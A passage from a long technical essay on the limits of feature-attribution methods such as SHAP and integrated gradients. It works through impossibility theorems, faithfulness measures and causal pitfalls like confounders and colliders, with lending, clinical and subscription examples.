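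He also concedes that explanations based on correlation may be enough for people who want only to detect patterns, biases or anomalies and don't plan to intervene. This concession matters more for importance scores than the previous one, and it fits the experiment in which SHAP helped people find an error in the training data. It also means that how much causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on its purpose, which is a much weaker claim than the title of his paper suggests.

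### Claims about the inside of a network

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies causal reasoning to claims about a network's internal parts. Its requirements are easier to meet than Karimi's. It says researchers should state which causal quantity a claim is about, which interventions they used, and what their evidence can identify.

Suppose researchers find a part of a language model that is active whenever the model reads a contract. This is only an association. They then switch the part off while the model answers 500 prompts, and the model uses fewer legal terms. Now they know the average effect of one intervention on those prompts. They don't yet know whether making the part more active would turn a recipe into legal prose, or whether the part was responsible for a particular sentence. Calling it "the contract part" could suggest that they have established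 all of this.

A causal claim about a model needs to specify the intervention. In Steerling-8B, the language model with labelled concepts, saying that a concept "causes" certain words could be exactly right about switching the concept off in the final layer but misleading about pushing it in earlier layers.

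## Whether an importance score can predict what the model would do

Suppose somebody doesn't care about causes in the world and only wants to know how a model's output would change if an input changed. Even then, an importance score may not help. Take two models with one feature each:

*f*(*x*) = *x*  and  *g*(*x*) = 3*x* − 2*x*²

Both models return 0 when *x* is 0 and 1 when *x* is 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, Shapley values and integrated gradients therefore give the feature a score of 1 in both. But if we raise the input to 1.1, the output of *f* rises to 1.1 and the output of *g* falls to 0.88. Kumar's example of a parabola showed that a high score can mislead people about one model. This pair shows that nobody could tell from the score alone whether the output will rise or fall, because the score is the same for both models.

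### No better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a theorem about this problem for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline (or from the average output), and linear if it satisfies the additivity axiom that Kumar and colleagues criticised.

Imagine a user who sees the scores and has to say whether the output would rise or fall if a feature rose slightly. She can use any rule she likes, including a random one. For each kind of model, we take the one on which her rule is least likely to be right. The theorem says that

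$$\min_{\text{rising models}}P(\text{she answers “rise”})+\min_{\text{falling models}}P(\text{she answers “fall”})\le 1$$

If she tosses a coin, her chances of being right about *f* and about *g* are each ½, which already add up to 1. If she answers "rise" 80% of the time when the score is 1, she will be right about *f* 80% of the time and about *g* 20% of the time.

The theorem makes two assumptions. One is that the possible models are flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this assumption. If we knew the model was a straight line, we could rule out *g* and calculate the slope. In the lending example, the applicant's salary is 15,000 below average and has a score of −15,000, so each extra dollar of salary on the form would have to add one dollar to her total.

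The other assumption is that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about. If she wants to know what resetting *x* from 1 to 0 would do, a score of 1 gives her the exact answer for both models.

The theorem covers integrated gradients and SHAP with marginal expectations, the version of SHAP that Janzing and colleagues interpret causally. The theorem does not refute their interpretation, because they are concerned with a different change from the one this user asks about.

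The theorem does not cover plain gradients, LIME or SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the input). Bilodeau and colleagues leave the version of SHAP that uses conditional expectations to future work. The gradient at *x* = 1 distinguishes our two models, since it is 1 for *f* and −1 for *g*, but it is reliable only for small changes in *x*. At *x* = 0.5, *g* has a slope of 1 and an output of 1, yet raising *x* to 1.5 reduces the output to 0.

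The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show how often scores mislead people about the models they use in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also give conditions under which the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time, and they ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP did poorly in the user experiment by Chen, Johnson and colleagues, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to contrived models.

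As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what we want to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. They argue that this can work better than many complicated attribution methods. Their guarantee requires about 20,000 runs, which takes very little computation for a lending formula but a lot for a large neural network. Two runs are enough to find the effect of one particular change. However, the remedy requires access to the model, which an applicant who has been refused a loan rarely has.

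### How much the model curves

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, trace the negative result to assumptions that are too general, and they show what more we need to know. They consider smooth models whose features all lie between 0 and 1, and scores that are complete, linear and zero for any feature the model ignores. Such scores equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder:

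$$\phi(x)=\nabla f(x)\odot(x-x')+r,\qquad \|r\|\le\frac{L\,d\,M}{2}$$

The symbol ⊙ means that we multiply feature by feature, and *x′* is the baseline. *M* is the model's greatest curvature, *d* is the number of features, and *L* limits how much the scores can change when the model's outputs change.

For *g*, the gradient part is −1 and the remainder is 2, so the score is 1 even though the model is falling. Its curvature is 4 and *L* is 2, so the bound on the remainder is 4, which is too loose to determine the sign of the slope. The gentler curve 1.1*x* − 0.1*x*² also has a score of 1, but its curvature is only 0.2, so the remainder is at most 0.2. Its slope must therefore be between 0.8 and 1.2, and the actual value is 0.9.

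So a score can reveal the model's local behaviour if we know the model is nearly linear, but people rarely know this about a black box. The bound also grows with the number of features, and it doesn't apply directly to the many neural networks whose outputs have sharp corners.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau think completeness is too restrictive and propose building scores from simpler pieces. One version scores a feature by the model's average output when that feature keeps its actual value and the others vary evenly. This score is reasonable, but it is again 1 for both *f* and *g*, so giving up completeness isn't enough to solve the problem.

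Some features matter without having any overall direction. *φ-Table* (2025) simulated an outcome from features with known roles, including two with linear effects, one with a symmetric curved effect and two that acted only in combination. In all 100 repetitions, a linear summary of the model gave the features with linear effects the correct sign. But many of the features with the highest average SHAP scores had no clear direction, and the ranking by SHAP score agreed only moderately with the ranking by size of linear effect.

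### Features that act together

One number per feature may also be too few to predict what the model would do. Suppose a lender approves applicants only if they have both a steady job and a clean record, and one applicant has both. Removing either feature would change her result from approval (1) to refusal (0), so each should get a score of 1. Removing both would also lower the result by only 1, so the two scores should add up to 1. No pair of scores can meet all three requirements. Scores of ½ each underestimate the effect of removing either feature alone, and scores of 1 each overestimate the effect of removing both.

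*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves lower bounds on this kind of error. For each subset of features, it measures the difference between the sum of the scores and the change in the output from inserting or deleting that subset, then adds up these errors over all subsets. Even for simple functions that multiply features together, no set of individual scores can bring the total below a certain minimum. In the paper's calculations, this minimum grows exponentially with the number of features.

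That growth is less alarming than it sounds, because the number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so the total would grow exponentially even if the average error stayed the same. You and colleagues also describe their features as correlated, but their proof is about features that interact in the function, whether or not they are correlated in the data.

They solve this by scoring groups of features. If the job and the clean record form one group with a score of 1, and the group counts as lost when either is missing, every prediction is correct. They prove that a sum of *m* products needs at most *m* groups for zero error, provided the groups match the products.

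Finding those groups is the hard part. Their system, also called Sum-of-Parts, learns up to 20 groups for each input and runs an existing neural network on each group separately. Its prediction is the weighted sum of the results, as Rudin would want. Within each group, though, the network is still a black box, and a user can't tell from a group's contribution what would happen if she changed half of the group's features.

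### Rankings that change when someone retrains the model

People often ignore the size of the scores and use only the ranking, but the ranking can change from one training run to the next when features are collinear (strongly correlated). *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of annual income and debt-to-income ratio. A lender could train the same type of model on the same records 20 times, changing only the random seed, and find that income ranked first in about half the runs and the debt ratio in the rest.

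They prove that no ranking can have all three of these properties:

- **Faithful:** it puts one feature above another whenever the model's own importance scores do.
- **Stable:** it is the same for every model the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete:** it always puts one feature above the other, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness in Bilodeau's theorem.)

The theorem assumes that for any two collinear features, the first scores higher in some possible model and the second scores higher in another. Suppose the ranking puts income above the debt ratio. Since the ranking is stable, it must also put income first for a model that relies more on the debt ratio, and it is unfaithful to that model. If the ranking puts the debt ratio first, it is unfaithful to a model that relies more on income. Caraker and colleagues verified this four-line proof in Lean, a program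 that checks mathematical arguments.

The theorem doesn't apply if the features are uncorrelated, if training always produces the same model, or if the training algorithm has a built-in bias toward one of the features. Otherwise, unstable rankings seem common. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had them. For one pair of features in a breast cancer dataset, the order reversed 48% of the time, close to the 50% that the theory predicts for two interchangeable features.

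The work also includes formulas for how unequally a model treats two collinear features, but these are much less certain. For boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, the basic formula predicts that at a correlation of 0.9 the favoured feature appears 5.26 times as often as the other. In tests, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. Lean can confirm only that a formula follows from its assumptions, not that the assumptions describe real software. Caraker and colleagues treat these figures as rough guides, and the impossibility theorem doesn't depend on them.

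Their remedy, DASH, averages the importance scores from many separately trained models. With at least 25 models, they say, fewer than 1% of comparisons reverse. Interchangeable features tie, so the ranking no longer orders every pair. This is useful for somebody studying the training procedure, but the lender uses one particular model to refuse people. If that model relies on income and ignores the debt ratio, a tie between the two misrepresents what it would do.

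The theorem is therefore no objection to using a single model's scores to describe that model, but it also doesn't show that the scores would predict well what the model would do. "Faithful" here means only that the ranking agrees with the scores, and the scores themselves could mislead people about the effects of changing an input. Caraker and colleagues misdescribe Bilodeau's theorem when they say it shows that completeness and linearity can't coexist. Shapley values have both properties, and Bilodeau's theorem is about what users can infer from methods that do.

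### Testing scores against actual changes

A defender of importance scores can reply that all these results concern particular methods and particular questions, and that anyone with access to the model can test whether a score answers theirs. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, provide a measure for this:

$$\mathrm{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^\top\phi-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

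*I* is the amount we subtract from each feature, drawn from a distribution the analyst chooses. The first term is the drop in output that the scores predict, and the bracket is the drop that actually occurs. This metric can test a list of scores directly because it compares predicted and actual changes in output, whereas Plumb's compares the outputs themselves. The scores have to be per unit of input, so we divide a Shapley value by the feature's distance from the baseline.

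For our curved model *g* at *x* = 1, that distance is 1, so the Shapley score stays at 1. The gradient is −1. They do well on different tests:

| Change to the input | Actual drop in output | Drop predicted by the Shapley score | Drop predicted by the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| From 1 to 0.9 | −0.08 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The Shapley score has an infidelity of zero for the large change but the wrong sign for the small one, and the reverse is true of the gradient.

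Yeh and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Gradients minimise infidelity for tiny changes to one feature at a time. Shapley values minimise it when we reset random groups of features to the baseline, choosing each group with a probability that depends on its size. If we only reset all the features at once, any complete method is optimal. So each method is best at predicting the effect of some kind of change to the input, and Bilodeau's theorem describes what happens when people use it to predict the effect of a different kind.

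Having the lowest possible infidelity may not mean much, however. Resetting the whole loan application to the average changes the total by 40,000. For that change, infidelity would be zero whether we attributed 15,000 to salary and 25,000 to the balance, or all 40,000 to salary. The best possible explanation for a distribution of changes can also be poor, since no pair of scores has zero error in the example of the job and the clean record.

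Yeh and colleagues also measure sensitivity, which is how much an explanation can change when the input changes slightly. An explanation that is the same for every input has the lowest possible sensitivity but is useless. However, they found that moderate averaging of an explanation over nearby inputs reduces both its sensitivity and its infidelity.

Other tests check only whether high-scoring features matter more than low-scoring ones. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) changes two features by the same amount and checks that the one with the higher score moves the prediction more. Correct Shapley values can fail this test even on a linear model. Suppose an applicant in the lending example earns 60,000 and has 29,000 in the bank. Her scores are −30,000 for salary and −5,000 for the balance, because her salary is far below average and her balance is nearly average. But an extra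 1,000 in the bank raises her total by 5,000, while an extra 1,000 of salary raises it by only 1,000.

Testers often evaluate importance scores for images with a deletion test, in which they replace the highest-scoring pixels first and measure how quickly the classifier's output falls. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, replacing pixels with black, noise, averages and other fillings. They found that the choice of filling strongly affected how the methods ranked, including which came first.

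In linear models too, which feature matters more depends on what deleting a feature means. Suppose the output is 2*x₁* + *x₂* and the input is (1, 5). If deleting a feature means setting it to zero, *x₂* matters more, because deleting it lowers the output by 5 rather than 2. If deleting means adding noise of the same size to either feature, *x₁* matters more, because its weight is larger. Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models, integrated gradients is among the optimal methods when deletion uses zeros, but plain gradients and SmoothGrad are optimal when it uses uniform noise.

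The reverse test starts with an empty image and inserts the highest-scoring pixels first. Its rankings were much more stable, but 80% of the result came from images very unlike real photographs. Every filling tested for the missing pixels either left information in the image or made it unrealistic. The paper proposes generating a filling for each classifier that the classifier's last layers treat as blank, which improves this trade-off but doesn't remove it.

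### Tests that disagree about the same explanation

Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting several measures of faithfulness, since the measures correlate only weakly. This is better than reporting only the most flattering one, but readers must still decide what to do when the measures conflict. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare infidelity with two measures for explanations that pick out a set of features. Sufficiency is how far the output falls if we keep only those features, and comprehensiveness is how far it falls if we remove them. They show that any two of the three measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

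For example, an invented lender gives an applicant 60 risk points for an unpaid debt and 90 for a large loan combined with a low salary. It counts only the higher figure and refuses anyone above 75. An applicant with all three problems scores 90 and is refused. One explanation of her refusal names the debt, and another names the size of the loan.

| Explanation | Points if we keep only this problem | Points if we remove only this problem |
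|---|---|---|
| Unpaid debt | 60 | 90 |
| Large loan | 0 | 60 |

The debt is the better explanation by sufficiency, because it preserves more of the score by itself, but the large loan is better by comprehensiveness, because removing the debt does not change the score.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither measure is mistaken, because the two test different claims. "Because of your debt" could mean that the debt was enough to produce a high score, or that the score depended on it. They rewrite eight existing measures in a common form and find that these differ in the claim they test, the altered inputs they use, and how they combine the results. Calling an explanation faithful doesn't settle any of these choices, so whoever picks a measure should justify it by how people will use the explanation.

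They apply this to the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. These notices must accurately state the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley value, using an approved applicant's profile as the baseline. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to ranking notices by a form of correlation. A notice ranks higher if replacing more of the factors it names tends to go with larger improvements in the applicant's score. They find that the legal setting supports some of the choices behind this procedure and leaves others open.

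Those choices matter for our invented applicant. If the approved profile has no risk points, the Shapley values are 40 for the debt and 25 each for the loan and the salary. A notice with room for one reason would name the debt. But paying it off wouldn't get her approved, whereas a smaller loan would. The law doesn't require lenders to explain how a factor counted against somebody, but one purpose of the notices is to help people improve their applications, and this notice wouldn't help her do that.

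### Scores without an agreed meaning

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, think a problem arises before anyone tests a score. They regard an explanation as a statistic of a function, which reduces a complicated model to a few numbers much as an average reduces a set of incomes to one. A statistic has an interpretation, in their sense, if it makes an intuitive idea precise and the connection between the two is clear. Counterfactual explanations qualify because it is clear which question they answer.

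They argue that feature attributions don't qualify. All the methods are meant to find the features that are "important" to a prediction, but they give very different results, so they can't all be precise versions of the same idea. By contrast, when mathematicians tried to define what a computer can calculate, several definitions that looked unrelated turned out to be equivalent, which was good evidence that they had captured the idea.

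Bordt and colleagues argue that benchmarks can't supply the missing interpretation. Statisticians choose between the mean and the median by knowing what each one measures and when it misleads, not by checking which scores higher on a collection of datasets. People constantly misread even well-understood statistics such as *p*-values, so they are likely to do worse with numbers that have no settled interpretation. Some assume that a feature with a score of zero is irrelevant, or that a classifier must be fair if race gets a score of zero. Like Freiesleben and König, Bordt and colleagues advise researchers to say which question a method answers. If a statistic for that question already exists, as it does for several notions of fairness, people should use it directly.

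This is mostly convincing, though the argument from disagreement proves a bit less than they suggest. It shows that the methods don't share a meaning, but each could still have a precise meaning of its own, and Yeh's results and Janzing's derivation supply several. However, these meanings seldom match what people want to know. A refused loan applicant may well ask what would happen if she paid off her debt, but is unlikely to ask for the debt's average effect over every order in which the lender could have filled in her form.

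## When an importance score says something about causes in the world

An importance score can describe an accurate model correctly and still give a false impression of the world. Suppose a clinic measures its patients' heights with their shoes on and records the height of their heels separately. The two features are the measured height, *X₁* = *Y* + *H*, and the heel height, *X₂* = *H*, where *Y* is the patient's real height. Subtracting the second from the first, *X₁* − *X₂*, predicts *Y* exactly.

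Heel height has a coefficient of −1 in this model, as large in magnitude as the coefficient of measured height. If the average heel is 2 centimetres high, heel height gets a marginal Shapley value of −3 for a patient in 5-centimetre heels. This is correct about the model, because entering a higher heel on the form lowers the prediction. But wearing higher heels doesn't reduce a person's real height, and heel height is unrelated to real height if tall and short people wear the same heels on average.

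### Features that only remove noise

Statisticians call a feature a suppressor variable if it is unrelated to the outcome by itself but improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues think suppressors are common in real data (*Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, 2024). For example, a disease might be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may still need a patient's age to determine whether her reading is high.

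The suppressor can get the larger coefficient. In one of their examples, both features contain noise and only the first is related to the outcome, so the second is the suppressor. In the best linear model, the second feature's coefficient is −*c s₁*/*s₂* times the first's, where *s₁* and *s₂* are the standard deviations of the noise in the two features and *c* is the correlation between the two kinds of noise. If *c* is 0.8 and the first feature is five times as noisy as the second, the suppressor's coefficient is four times as large as the first feature's, with the opposite sign.

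Haufe and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations all assign importance to suppressors. Doing so helps these methods score well on tests of faithfulness. For example, shuffling the heel heights makes the clinic's predictions worse, so a method that ranks heel height highly passes.

They also question whether a model really "uses" a suppressor. If a patient puts on higher heels, both of her measurements rise by the same amount and the prediction doesn't change. But the prediction does change if a clerk mistypes the heel height, so the objection goes too far. The model uses heel height in the sense that Janzing and colleagues have in mind.

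Their practical point is stronger. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that a doctor could decide whether to trust a prediction by looking at the symptoms LIME highlights. If LIME highlights something she knows is unrelated to the disease, she may reject the model, even though the model might need that feature to be accurate. Choosing an inherently interpretable model doesn't help her. Even with a formula as simple as *X₁* − *X₂*, we have to know how the clinic took the measurements to understand why heel height is included.

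### Breakfast before a glucose test

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, try to remove this kind of misleading credit with a causal graph. In their main example, a doctor tests a patient's blood glucose for signs of diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The reading is

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

*C* is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. *Y* is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes and 0 for the rest, and it is unrelated to *C*. *U* is noise with a standard deviation of 10.

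Once we know the reading, however, the size of the breakfast helps predict diabetes. By these figures, a patient with a reading of 140 has a 93% chance of diabetes if her breakfast was average, but a 21% chance if *C* was 85, because the larger breakfast accounts for more of the reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore give large breakfasts negative scores, as if eating one protected against diabetes.

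Glucose is a collider here, meaning a common effect of two variables. Two unrelated causes become associated among people who have the same value of their common effect. To avoid this, Martin and Haufe change how the Shapley calculation treats the other features. When they measure what a feature *Xⱼ* adds to a group *S*, they set the features in *S* instead of observing them:

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j,\,do(S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(S)]$$

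Suppose a doctor brought everyone's glucose to 140 with an infusion. The readings would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes, so we could not use what somebody ate to infer whether she had diabetes. Martin and Haufe's method therefore gives breakfast a score of zero. Knowing about breakfast still makes the glucose reading more informative, but the method credits glucose for this. Martin and Haufe prove that the method always gives a feature zero if no path in the causal graph makes it associated with the outcome.

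Unlike do-Shapley values, their method doesn't intervene on the feature it scores. In this example, do-Shapley values would be zero even for glucose, since raising someone's glucose doesn't cause diabetes. Causal Shapley values, which explain the model's output, would still give a large breakfast a negative score.

A positive cc-Shapley value therefore doesn't mean that a feature is a cause. In the earlier example, a gene raises the chances of both smoking and cancer, and smoking is harmless. If the gene is the only other feature, smoking adds 2.7 percentage points when it comes first and nothing once we have set the gene. Smoking's cc-Shapley value is the average, +1.35 points, although giving it up wouldn't lower the risk of cancer. The method removes one source of false credit, but it doesn't remove the false credit due to confounding.

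Martin and Haufe also simulated patients who had skipped breakfast, with body mass index and average blood sugar as additional features. Ordinary Shapley values suggested that a high body mass index lowered the risk of diabetes, even though body mass index on its own was associated with a higher risk. The cc-Shapley values for body mass index were positive.

They then generated 3,000 random linear causal models and compared one feature's coefficient with and without a second feature. When the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it often changed the coefficient a lot, but setting it made almost no difference. In this experiment, an algorithm learned the causal graphs from the data, which was possible because the relations were linear and the noise wasn't normally distributed.

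The evidence from real data is weaker. In measurements of eight proteins, a protein called PKC had a slight positive association with the target protein. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, and its cc-Shapley values were slightly positive. Nobody knows the correct scores, so Martin and Haufe mostly judge the results by whether they agree with each protein's association by itself. They also argue that such single-feature associations aren't enough, because features can matter in combination. (Their example is the product of two independent features that are each 0 or 1. It doesn't work, since each feature is associated with the product by itself, but it would work if the values were −1 and 1.)

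The method needs the causal graph and two new models for every group of other features, so it is currently practical only for small problems.

### Why customers renew their subscriptions

SHAP's own documentation warns against using the scores to choose what to change. The warning appears in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including SHAP co-creator Scott Lundberg. They simulate 10,000 customers who decide whether to renew a subscription, so they know the true effect of every feature.

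They trained a model on eight features and plotted the SHAP scores against each feature's values. The model didn't know how much each customer needed the product or how many bugs she had encountered. The results for five of the features were:

| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP scores | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Health of the economy | Raises renewal | Raises renewal by a similar amount |
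| Bugs reported | Raise renewal | None |
| Discount | Lowers renewal | Raises it slightly |
| Advertising spend | Raises renewal | None |
| Sales calls | Raise renewal a little | Raise it more |

The economy's scores were right because the economy was unrelated to the other features, including the hidden ones. Customers who needed the product reported more bugs and were more likely to renew. The sales team gave the largest discounts to customers who seemed uninterested, many of whom left anyway. Need for the product was a hidden confounder for both bug reports and discounts.

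Advertising had a different problem. The company spent more on customers who used the product often or had recently upgraded, and both of these did affect renewal. The model had data on both, but the training procedure favours simple models. Advertising spend summarised the two in a single feature, so the model relied on it, and the SHAP scores correctly showed that reliance.

The error about advertising can be repaired with double machine learning, which has three steps:

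1. Train a model to predict advertising spend from the other features.
2. Train a second model to predict renewal from the same features.
3. Test whether the part of advertising spend that the first model fails to predict is related to the part of renewal that the second model fails to predict.

If advertising causes renewals, customers who see more of it than their other features predict should also renew more often than those features predict. Dillon and colleagues found no evidence of this (*p* = 0.85), which matches the true effect of zero. But when they used the method on discounts, it still estimated a large negative effect, because it can adjust only for measured confounders.

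Sales calls need the opposite treatment, because adjusting for later interactions with the customer would remove part of the effect being measured. A call leads to further interactions, and the model divided the importance between the two features. When Dillon and colleagues retrained the model on sales calls alone, the scores agreed better with the true effect. In the simulation's equations, only about an eighth of a call's effect is direct. The rest comes from the interactions that follow and from convincing customers that they need the product.

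Dillon and colleagues suggest that when in doubt about whether to adjust for a feature, adjusting is usually safer, because it tends to hide real effects rather than create false ones. The glucose test is an exception, because adjusting for the reading makes breakfast appear to have an effect that it doesn't have.

For discounts, the company would have to measure how much customers need the product or find some source of randomness. It could run an experiment that assigns discounts at random. When it can't assign something directly, it could encourage a random group of customers, for example with an email about a new feature, and study the results.

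### When a partial dependence plot shows a real effect

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes as we vary one feature, giving everyone the same value each time and leaving their other features unchanged. Each point is a marginal expectation over the other features.

The statisticians Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie pointed out that the formula for this plot is the same as Pearl's formula for the effect of an intervention. If *C* stands for the other features, Pearl's formula, which also appears in *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification*, is

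$$P(Y\mid do(X=x))=\sum_{c}P(Y\mid X=x,\,C=c)\,P(C=c)$$

A partial dependence plot replaces the first probability on the right with the model's prediction. The plot therefore shows the real effect of *X* if the model's predictions are correct and *C* is a suitable set of features to adjust for. According to *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, *C* is suitable if none of its features is a direct or indirect effect of *X* and if *C* blocks every "backdoor path" between *X* and *Y*. A backdoor path is one that begins with an arrow pointing into *X*, and confounders create misleading associations through such paths.

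In the flu example, half of the people are old. If we set everyone to vaccinated in the model that includes age, the average prediction is 8.5%, halfway between 16% for old people and 1% for young people. If we set everyone to unvaccinated, it is 12.5%. Assuming that age is the only confounder, the vaccine reduces the risk by 4 points. A model without age leaves the backdoor path open, so its plot would rise by 5 points.

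The same model's plot for age is misleading. It shows a 15-point difference between old and young people because it gives both groups the same vaccination rate. But 80% of the old people are vaccinated and only 20% of the young, so the actual difference is 12.6 points. Age affects vaccination, which breaks the first condition. We therefore have to check the conditions separately for each feature, and a single model's importance scores usually cover some features that meet them and some that don't.

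In the subscription example, the other recorded features are suitable for advertising but not for discounts. A perfectly accurate model would give a flat plot for advertising, so its false effect came from the model's shortcut. Improving the model's accuracy would not fix the plot for discounts. *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions* describes causal versions of these plots for when the causal graph is known.

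### Permutation importance and treatment effects

Fisher and colleagues prove that permutation importance can also depend on real causal effects. Suppose *T* is a treatment that people either get (1) or don't (0), and *C* is everything else the model knows about them. *Y₁* is the outcome a person would have with the treatment, and *Y₀* is the outcome she would have without it. CATE(*C*), the conditional average treatment effect, is the average of *Y₁* − *Y₀* among people with the same *C*. The importance of the treatment is then

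$$1+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid T,C)]}\sum_{t\in\{0,1\}}\Bigl\{\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y_1-Y_0\mid T=t]\bigr)^2+\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathrm{CATE}(C)\mid T=t\bigr)\Bigr\}$$

The sum grows with the size of the average effect and with how much the effect varies between groups of people. The fraction is larger when the treatment is neither very rare nor nearly universal, and when chance has little influence on the outcome.

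The result assumes that we measure squared error and that the model returns the true average outcome for every combination of *T* and *C*. Among people with the same *C*, treatment must be unrelated to *Y₁* and *Y₀*, which rules out unmeasured confounders. For every value of *C*, there must be both treated and untreated people.

Even when all of this holds, the score is hard to interpret as an effect. In the flu example, the vaccine lowers the risk by 4 percentage points in both age groups and half of the people have it, so Var(*T*) is 0.25. The sum is 2 × 0.04², or 0.0032, and the average unexplained variance is about 0.09. The importance of vaccination is therefore about 1.009, barely above 1, the value for no reliance. Yet the vaccine prevents almost a third of flu cases. The score is low because even the best model can't predict who will catch flu, so shuffling the vaccination column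 increases its errors only slightly.

Squaring the effect also removes its sign, so the score doesn't show whether a treatment helps or harms. A treatment that helps half of the patients and harms the other half by the same amount has an average effect of zero but an importance above 1. The score could be useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a treatment does anything, but a doctor can't use it to decide whom to treat.

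The formula describes the best possible model, and a trained model may rely on the treatment more or less than the best one does. Fisher and colleagues suggest calculating the highest and lowest importance of a feature among all models of a certain type that predict about equally well. If at least one of those models relies on the feature exactly as much as the best possible model does, the range includes the correct score. They used the same idea to study COMPAS without access to its formula, and concluded that race, sex and features that stand in for them were probably not the dominant factors in its scores.

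### Finding direct causes by changing the model's inputs

In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) ask when a simpler score identifies real causes. For each case, they change one yes-or-no feature from 0 to 1, leave the other features alone and record how much the predicted probability changes. The score is the average change over all cases.

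They give conditions under which this score is nonzero for direct causes of the outcome and zero for everything else:

- The model matches the probabilities in the data exactly.
- Variables are independent in the data only where the causal graph requires it.
- There are no unobserved variables.
- None of the features is an effect of the outcome.

An analyst needs to know only that all the features come before the outcome, not how they affect one another. That requirement excludes the heel and glucose examples, where the outcome affects a feature: real height affects measured height, and diabetes affects glucose. The false effect of advertising came from a model that didn't match the data exactly.

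The theorem seems slightly too strong, because effects can cancel. Suppose half the patients are women, and a treatment raises men's chances of recovery by 20 percentage points and lowers women's by the same amount. The average change is zero, although the treatment directly affects everyone. The theorem's conditions allow this, for example if men get the treatment more often than women. So a nonzero score is better evidence that a feature is a cause than a zero score is that it isn't.

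Cheng and colleagues accept that some causes usually go unobserved. If a feature is a cause or effect of a hidden direct cause, they accept it as a substitute, and it also gets a nonzero score. Other features may get false credit, and a simple independence test can remove some but not all of them. They report that the remaining errors were rare in experiments on partly simulated data. When a hidden cause has no observed substitute, they think the score has no causal interpretation.

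Whether a feature is an acceptable substitute for an unmeasured cause depends on how the importance score will be used. For example, the number of bugs a customer reports is a substitute for her need for the product, which isn't measured. An expert checking whether the model has picked up something real may be satisfied with that substitute. But a manager who used the score to decide what to change would wrongly conclude that the product should have more bugs.

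### What a score of zero means

As Bordt and colleagues noted, some people take a score of zero to mean that a feature is irrelevant. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, show that "irrelevant" has several meanings, and that a feature can be irrelevant in one sense and not in another. The examples in this section and earlier ones fit their scheme:

| Feature | Associated with the outcome by itself? | Adds information to the other features? | Affects the outcome? |
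|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless smoking, when nobody has recorded the gene | Yes | Yes | No |
| Breakfast before the glucose test | No | Yes | No |
| Advertising spend | Yes | No | No |
| A cause that acts only through another recorded feature | Yes | No | Yes |

The last row shows that a cause doesn't always improve a prediction. If salary affects repayment only through savings, it adds nothing to an accurate model that already uses savings. A method that measures what salary adds to the other features will correctly return zero, even though a raise would make a borrower more likely to repay.

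Raskutti and colleagues also ask whether a zero from each method proves what people take it to prove. Often a zero is guaranteed when a feature has no effect but can also occur when it has one. Integrated gradients gives a score of zero to any input the model ignores, but a zero can also occur when the output rises along one part of the path and falls along another. Causal Shapley values have the same limitation, because what a feature adds to some groups of features can cancel what it takes away from others. A flat partial dependence plot shows that a feature has no average effect on the prediction. But if a model multiplies two independent features and the second averages zero, the plot for the first will be flat even though the model depends on that feature.

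Retraining the model without a feature gives a clearer answer. If the lowest achievable error stays the same, that type of model doesn't need the feature for prediction. As the salary example shows, this still doesn't establish whether the feature is a cause.

In one of their simulations, six features tracked hidden variables that determined the outcome but had no effect on it themselves. All six were relevant in every other sense, and no way of scoring the model could have revealed that they had no effect.

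Randomisation makes the senses agree more closely. Raskutti and colleagues prove that a randomly assigned feature is unrelated to the outcome exactly when it has no effect on it, provided the data include every value of the feature that somebody might want to set. The result concerns the feature's association with the outcome when other features are ignored. Even in an experiment, a model that also includes something the treatment changes, such as antibodies after a vaccination, may predict the outcome just as well without the treatment.

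### How people use the scores

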